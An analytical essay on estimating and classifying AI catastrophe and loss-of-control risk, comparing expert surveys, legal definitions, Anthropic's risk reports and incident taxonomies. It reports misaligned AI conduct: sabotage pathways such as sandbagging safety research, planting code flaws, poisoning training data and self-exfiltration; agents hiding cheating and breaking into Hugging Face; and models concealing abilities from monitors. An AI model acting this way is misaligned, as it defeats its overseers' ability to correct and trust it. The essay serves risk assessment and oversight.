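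Whether an analyst adds up scenario probabilities or divides a total among scenarios, the sums are right only if no catastrophe belongs to two scenarios. When adding, a longer list tends to raise the total because people are reluctant to write down very small probabilities. Someone who never goes below 1% will reach at least 6% with six scenarios and at least 24% with 24, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Starting from a total prevents this, but the analyst still needs a way to estimate the total, and she may give too small a share to any scenario missing from her list.

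### The 2020 survey of researchers

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, to divide up the risk. They received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

- the classic superintelligence scenario
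- Part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- Part 1 of the same story
- a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war
- other scenarios

The organisers worded the options to avoid overlap. For example, Part 1 excluded any catastrophe that also involved Part 2 or the superintelligence scenario.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for the last option. Despite these similar medians, respondents disagreed a lot. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Every scenario received an answer of 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

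About 69% of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than they did when they entered the field. They may have come to think that something else would happen first, rather than found a flaw in the scenario.

The 20% for other scenarios is a poor measure of unknown dangers. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, but a few were variations on the takeover scenarios already on the list.

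### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

The survey's six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options were meant to cover every case. The medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%.

Nobody made a mistake. Medians behave this way when people disagree about which scenario is most likely, as in this example with three respondents:

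| | Takeover | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The median for a scenario does not reflect a lone respondent who thinks that scenario likely, so the medians may not add up to the total. Means do add up, which makes them better for dividing a total among scenarios. In the 2020 survey, the mean shares were 49% for the three takeover scenarios together, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for other scenarios.

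The three takeover scenarios had means of 16%, 16% and 18%, close to the 17% that each of six options would get from an even split. Most researchers still had clear favourites, and 64% gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. The means are close together largely because researchers favoured different scenarios.

### Turning a share into a probability

All the answers in the 2020 survey are conditional on a catastrophe that may never happen. To get the probability of a scenario, an analyst has to multiply its share by the probability of an AI catastrophe:

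P(scenario) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(scenario given AI catastrophe)

The table does this for three possible totals.

| Scenario | Mean share | If the total is 1% | If the total is 10% | If the total is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (three scenarios) | 49% | 0.49% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| War or misuse | 26% | 0.26% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Other | 25% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Two researchers could agree on every share and still differ thirtyfold in their estimates of the total risk, so the 49% is not the probability of an AI takeover.

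An analyst can also estimate the total risk from the risk of one scenario. Suppose she thinks the probability of takeover is 5%, about the same as Carlsmith's original estimate for power-seeking AI. If takeover makes up 49% of the total risk, the total is 5 ÷ 0.49, or about 10%. This estimate is rough because the categories don't quite match, since some versions of Part 1 involve no power-seeking and some of the "other" scenarios do.

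The calculation can also go wrong when the total and the share are averages. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 50% and takeover a 60% share of that, which makes takeover 30% likely. A second expert's numbers are 2% and 10%, which makes it 0.2% likely. The average of their answers is 15.1%. But multiplying their average total (26%) by their average share (35%) gives only 9.1%, because the expert with the higher total also gives takeover a larger share. It is better to multiply each expert's numbers before averaging, but this is impossible with the 2020 shares because the published results include no estimates of the total.

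### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues started from individual risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The study divided AI risk into 24 domains, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the domains they knew about, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. For each domain, they distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two policy scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce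 them.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. With mitigations, it was above 10% in only five domains but still at least 5% in all 24.

| Domain | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
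| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The 17% comes from adding back the eight percentage points by which mitigations lowered the figure for AI pursuing its own goals. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. A different group of similar experts could easily have ranked these two risks in the opposite order.

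Two of these domains partly match power-seeking AI. "AI pursuing its own goals" includes power-seeking along with any other behaviour that conflicts with what users want. One expert's example was a coding agent that deletes a production database while doing its work. The damage might be small at one company, but the expert expected "mayhem" if an agent deleted a government database of airline passengers. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a misaligned AI or a human criminal uses them. A misaligned AI that built a biological weapon would fit both domains.

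Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment was one of the domains where they disagreed more than usual. Some expected misaligned AI to cause sudden, enormous harm if it appeared at all. Others thought current kinds of AI had no goals of their own. Very few of the experts may therefore have given an estimate close to the 17% average.

The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described them in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law. Estimated probabilities fell most for the risks that started with the highest ones, but those could also fall further than the rest.

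### Why nobody should add the 24 figures

If 18 domains each have a probability of at least 10%, their sum is at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating them as independent looks more sensible, and 18 independent risks of 10% would give

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But a world that handles one of these risks badly will probably handle others badly too. If the averages are right, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest average, to 100%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers say people should not combine the figures.

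Some domains also cause harm in others. Racing between developers doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could lead a company to release a system that helps terrorists build a weapon. That one disaster would fit under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, and probably under governance failure too.

The experts dealt with the overlap between risks in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophic harm because it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because its consequences belonged under other risks. Either approach is reasonable, but the averages combine estimates that count the same disaster several times with estimates meant to count it once.

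### A low threshold for catastrophe

The study's threshold is one million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or $100 billion in losses, a level Hurricane Katrina reached. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts considered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and used the highest level that any one kind reached.

The threshold for financial loss was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial run, partly because some of the risks already cost more than that a year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

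The question also left experts to decide whether the harm had to come from a single event. One expert doubted that even pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. Experts would call this catastrophic only if they added up the harm across years.

News reports can make the threshold sound much higher than it is. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) begins with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". It mentions the $100 billion alternative only later, so someone who read just the first sentence would misunderstand what the experts had predicted.

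Estimating existential risk from these figures also requires the probability that a catastrophe of this size grows into a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith gave 40% for a similar step, and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument gave 5%. Multiplying these by the 17% for AI pursuing its own goals gives 6.8% and 0.9%. Both results are probably too high, because Carlsmith's step starts from a trillion dollars of damage by power-seeking systems, while the Delphi figure includes much smaller losses from systems that may not seek power.

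### Estimates of the total

Other researchers have asked directly about the worst outcomes. 80,000 Hours reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament and of Katja Grace's 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The table lists these results alongside those of the Delphi study.

| Year of answers | Who answered | What they estimated | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
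| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None | 5% (median) |
| 2025 | Delphi experts on misalignment | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm from AI pursuing its own goals | 2030 | About 17% (mean) |

The table is not evidence that experts became far more worried between 2022 and 2025, because the last row uses a much lower threshold, different respondents and a different kind of average. 80,000 Hours advises against taking the Delphi figures too literally or comparing them with other estimates.

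All these answers are also old for this field. The Delphi experts finished answering in November 2025, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The tournament and the 2023 survey came before AI agents were doing much of the research at leading companies.

### How the question changes the answer

Saeri and colleagues compare their Delphi results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, 800 times higher than their own. Forecasters in those tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. The difference in thresholds probably explains much of the gap, but the two groups also contained different kinds of people, so the comparison can't show how much.

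Vague wording has a less predictable effect. Respondents to the 2023 survey could take "extremely bad" to include permanent disempowerment, a collapse of civilisation or a future full of suffering, so two researchers with identical expectations could give different answers. An organiser who wants a figure for extinction has to ask about extinction alone.

The Delphi experts' ranking of risks also changed when they were asked about concern instead of severity. Each expert could pick the three risks that worried them most, this time from all 24 domains. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Some experts may have been picking risks they knew mainly from the news, or weighing harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

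The estimates also depend on whether one uses a mean or a median. In the 2020 survey, the superintelligence scenario had a mean share of 16% but a median of no more than 12.5%, because a few people gave it very high probabilities. If the Delphi answers had a similar pattern, their medians would be lower than the published means. A median would better represent a typical expert's view, but it would not reflect how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

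### How respondents and categories change it

The tournament gives the clearest evidence that risk estimates depend on who is asked. AI experts and superforecasters assessed the same risk in the same year, and the experts' estimate was about eight times as high.

Organisers also have limited control over who replies. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and only 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers. The experts rated only their own specialities, and someone who has spent years studying a danger may be unusually worried about it. The 2020 survey has a similar weakness, because people who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe are less likely to work at an AI safety organisation.

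The choice of categories also influences the answers. Three of the six options in the 2020 survey were takeover scenarios. If the organisers had offered one takeover option and divided misuse into terrorism, coups and surveillance, respondents might well have given takeover less than 49%. Researchers could measure this effect by giving different lists to two randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

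The Delphi categories have the opposite problem, because they split power-seeking among several domains. An expert who feared that a misaligned AI would launch cyberattacks could have recorded that fear under the AI's goals, its capabilities or both. A future survey could avoid this by asking one direct question about power-seeking AI that specifies the harm, the deadline and the policies to assume.

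Experts and superforecasters would still disagree even if the question were perfectly worded. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a few years, and they know less than the experts about how AI works. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That pattern doesn't show which group is right about AI, since nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer one group should report both figures.

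## Using the classification in company and government risk assessments

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI long before experts agree on how likely a catastrophe is. They usually do so by turning categories of risk into rules about what developers must assess, how much risk is allowed and who has to respond. A poor category does more harm in a rule than in a research paper, because busy staff may assess only what the rule lists.

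### Legal definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names four systemic risks and, as Uuk and colleagues note, loss of control is among them. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those who sign must assess and reduce all four risks.

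In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Developers have to examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the tools and settings people give it, which roughly match the three plausibility questions about capability, propensity and circumstances. They must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the Code lists.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Saeri and colleagues used a threshold for catastrophe that was 100 times higher in dollars and 20,000 times higher in deaths,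 so a risk can count as catastrophic under SB 53 and still fall far below the top level of their survey.

A bipartisan US bill from September 2025 defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly. According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the definition includes an AI system acting contrary to human instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Read literally, it covers even minor failures, such as a chatbot writing 200 words when asked for 100.

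These definitions classify the freight case differently. The bill's definition would already apply when the agent first diverted company money, because the agent was pursuing an unintended goal. SB 53's threshold might never be met, even after the copies controlled the ports, because people lost their influence over several years rather than in a single incident.

A regulator can use a vague definition to decide what to study, but when a company could be fined, its staff need to know in advance which events count. A broad definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports, while one based on single incidents can exclude harm that builds up slowly.

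### How one company reaches a rating

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer applies its own categories. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model, Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's summary, lists three threat models in the report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, lists four, apparently because it separates new chemical and biological weapons from known ones. The table draws on that commentary and on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

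| Threat model | August rating | Change since the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from "very low", after Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests |
| Automated AI research | Low | Anthropic was less confident in the rating |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | No higher than low | Up, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safeguard |

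Anthropic calls the misalignment category "sabotage" in its February *Risk Report* (2026). It concerns a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

- deliberately doing poor work across safety research
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
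- leaving hidden flaws in code that could help later misaligned models
- tampering with the data used to train later models
- copying itself outside the company and operating there
- running inside the company without permission over a long period
- undermining research at other major AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Some of these pathways match Carlsmith's mechanisms. A model that copies itself outside the company needs compute, and undermining government decisions overlaps with social influence. But most of the pathways concern AI research itself, and none is specifically about money, hired helpers or automated infrastructure. The list suits a company that uses its models heavily for its own code and research, while an electricity company would need to change it.

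To rate the total, Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds. The expected harm from each is roughly

P(it exists) × harm if nobody stops it × P(nobody stops it)

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
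| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Low, combined with harm | Combined with the previous column | Low |

Anthropic also considers harm through pathways not on its list and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment, and rates both low. Its overall rating is therefore a judgement based on verbal ratings, which are hard to multiply without knowing what probabilities they stand for. For example, two "low" probabilities multiply to 1% if "low" means 10%, but to 0.01% if it means 1%.

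Much of the argument rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight unnoticed. Anthropic needs this claim to treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. If the claim is wrong, several ratings in the table are all too low. Suppose an analyst gives severe misalignment a 1% chance of existing and a 10% chance of going unstopped if it exists, for a combined risk of 0.1%. If she learned that the model was good at avoiding detection, she might raise these estimates to 5% and 80%, making the combined risk 4%, or forty times as high.

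Anthropic acknowledges that its models might hide their abilities better than it believes. It also became less confident in one supporting argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this offers little reassurance to anyone worried that Claude might be hiding something.

Outside review can help, depending on what the reviewers can see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research, and it found a problem there.

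### Just below a threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI's contribution to research rather than to faster growth in computing power or some other input.

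Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

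METR concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. Although the risk from the July models was low, METR thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself and not METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

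The two sides were not measuring quite the same thing. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities overall.

Still, the August wording was a poor way to report an estimate so close to the threshold. A model that speeds up research 1.97 times is about as dangerous as one that speeds it up 2.03 times, but a reader who sees only "not yet" may assume the model is well below the threshold. Companies need thresholds to know when to act, but they should publish the estimate and its uncertainty along with the verdict, and decide in advance what to do when the range includes the threshold. For instance, they could treat the threshold as met until better evidence shows that it isn't.

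### Warning levels

A government watching many companies needs to notice when the overall situation is getting worse. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. Analysts list indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that could signal loss of control, then look for documented cases. The institute lists seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

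The documented cases determine the warning level:

| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
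| 5 | Controls fundamentally broken, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

The list of indicators mixes causes with mechanisms. Goal misgeneralisation is a reason why a system might misbehave, while acquiring resources is a means of gaining power. This matters little when any indicator is enough to raise concern, but it matters more at level 4, where analysts count indicators. If an AI lies to its operator to hide a forbidden goal, that single lie could count as three indicators: scheming, deception and manipulation.

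The OpenAI incident of 2026 is also difficult to place. The agents gained access they should not have had, tried to hide their cheating and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which sounds like level 4. But they did so during training and evaluations, which suggests level 1. The levels are based on the assumption that a test affects nothing outside it, and Hugging Face was not part of the test. A better scale would rate where the harm occurred separately from where the model was running.

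The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If so, rising levels could give governments time to prepare. The levels would be much less useful against a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, because the level could jump from 1 to 5 in a single incident.

### Whether people can regain control

Ross Gruetzemacher's May 2026 taxonomy, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first divides incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Response plans are useful only where control can be regained. Preparing for the other cases requires strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible.

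Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever responders do. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, as when many systems interact too fast for people to intervene. He recommends escalating measures for adversarial cases. For accidental ones, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Each type has three severity classes, numbered 0 to 2.

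Responders could easily mistake one type for the other. In the freight case, missing money and false records might look like a software fault. If managers restarted the agent, it would still have its unintended objective. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his scope, but responders can't use his second division until someone has established the type of incident.

He also treats gradual disempowerment as accidental, which fits its cause but doesn't lead to the right remedy. Circuit breakers work when interrupting a process stops it and lets normal life resume. If people have lost the skills to run farms and power stations without AI, interrupting the AI may leave them worse off.

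An incident's severity includes the harm caused by the response to it. In Gruetzemacher's highest class of adversarial incident, governments might shut down power or industry, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential catastrophe. Food reserves and spare power supplies would reduce that damage, and leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it. He argues that such preparations could also deter a power-seeking AI by making a takeover less likely to succeed.

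### Hacking in four assessments

Each of these users would file the same mechanism differently. The table shows where hacking would belong, partly by inference from the definitions.

| User | Where hacking belongs | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator using the EU Code | Cyberattacks, loss of control or both | Whether the event meets a legal definition |
| A developer using Anthropic's threat models | Evidence about misalignment, if nobody authorised the attack | Whether it changes a rating or crosses a threshold |
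| An analyst using the Institute for Security and Technology's levels | Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Whether it happened in real use, and how often |
| A responder using *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Adversarial, if the AI is resisting control | Whether people can recover, and at what cost |

Officials who classify a model's hacking ability only as a misuse risk, or only as a loss-of-control risk, may overlook the other risk. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, much of the public discussion was about misuse. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should also ask what such a model will do on its own when it has a difficult goal and some autonomy.

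Filing an event in two places causes few problems if the entries refer to each other. The four users could keep their own categories and share one description of what happened, including who gave the instructions, what the AI gained, who was harmed and whether people regained control.

### Risks without a category

The worst failure of a classification is to leave out a risk, because nobody is then responsible for assessing it. Gradual disempowerment, for example, need not involve a single incident, so SB 53's threshold doesn't fit it. It could also occur without a misbehaving model, and therefore without any of the seven indicators or misalignment at Anthropic. Of the schemes compared here, only Gruetzemacher's includes it by name, and the remedy he offers doesn't suit it.

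A risk assessment can also include the right category but define the danger within it too narrowly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. One criticism in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate research completely.

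A catch-all category helps only if someone looks for what belongs in it. Anthropic's February list had an entry for other pathways, and in August the company argued that its threat modelling was sufficient. The outside reader found that argument unsatisfying because it amounted to saying that Anthropic had tried hard and these eight pathways were the best it could think of. Anthropic could strengthen the argument by asking independent teams to list pathways before seeing its own list, and by publishing any that fit none of the eight.

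### Ratings that go out of date

A low rating applies to particular models at a particular time. Anthropic's February rating for automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In April the company introduced Mythos Preview, which, unlike its earlier models, could automatically find large numbers of serious software flaws. When METR published its review of the February report in May, it noted that the rating did not apply to Mythos Preview.

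The August assessment also became outdated quickly. It covered models as of 15 July, and METR's review of its section on automated research appeared on 5 November, almost four months later.

Anthropic justifies its low misalignment rating partly by noting that it trained its newest models much like earlier ones, which had shown no severe, widespread misalignment. This is reasonable evidence about Model 2, which was only slightly more capable than Mythos 5. It would be weaker evidence about a much more capable model, and Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

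A rating should name the models it covers and the events that would invalidate it, such as a new training method, much wider access to company systems or a large rise in test scores. A fixed expiry date also helps, but it isn't enough when a company can release a far more capable model two months after its last assessment.
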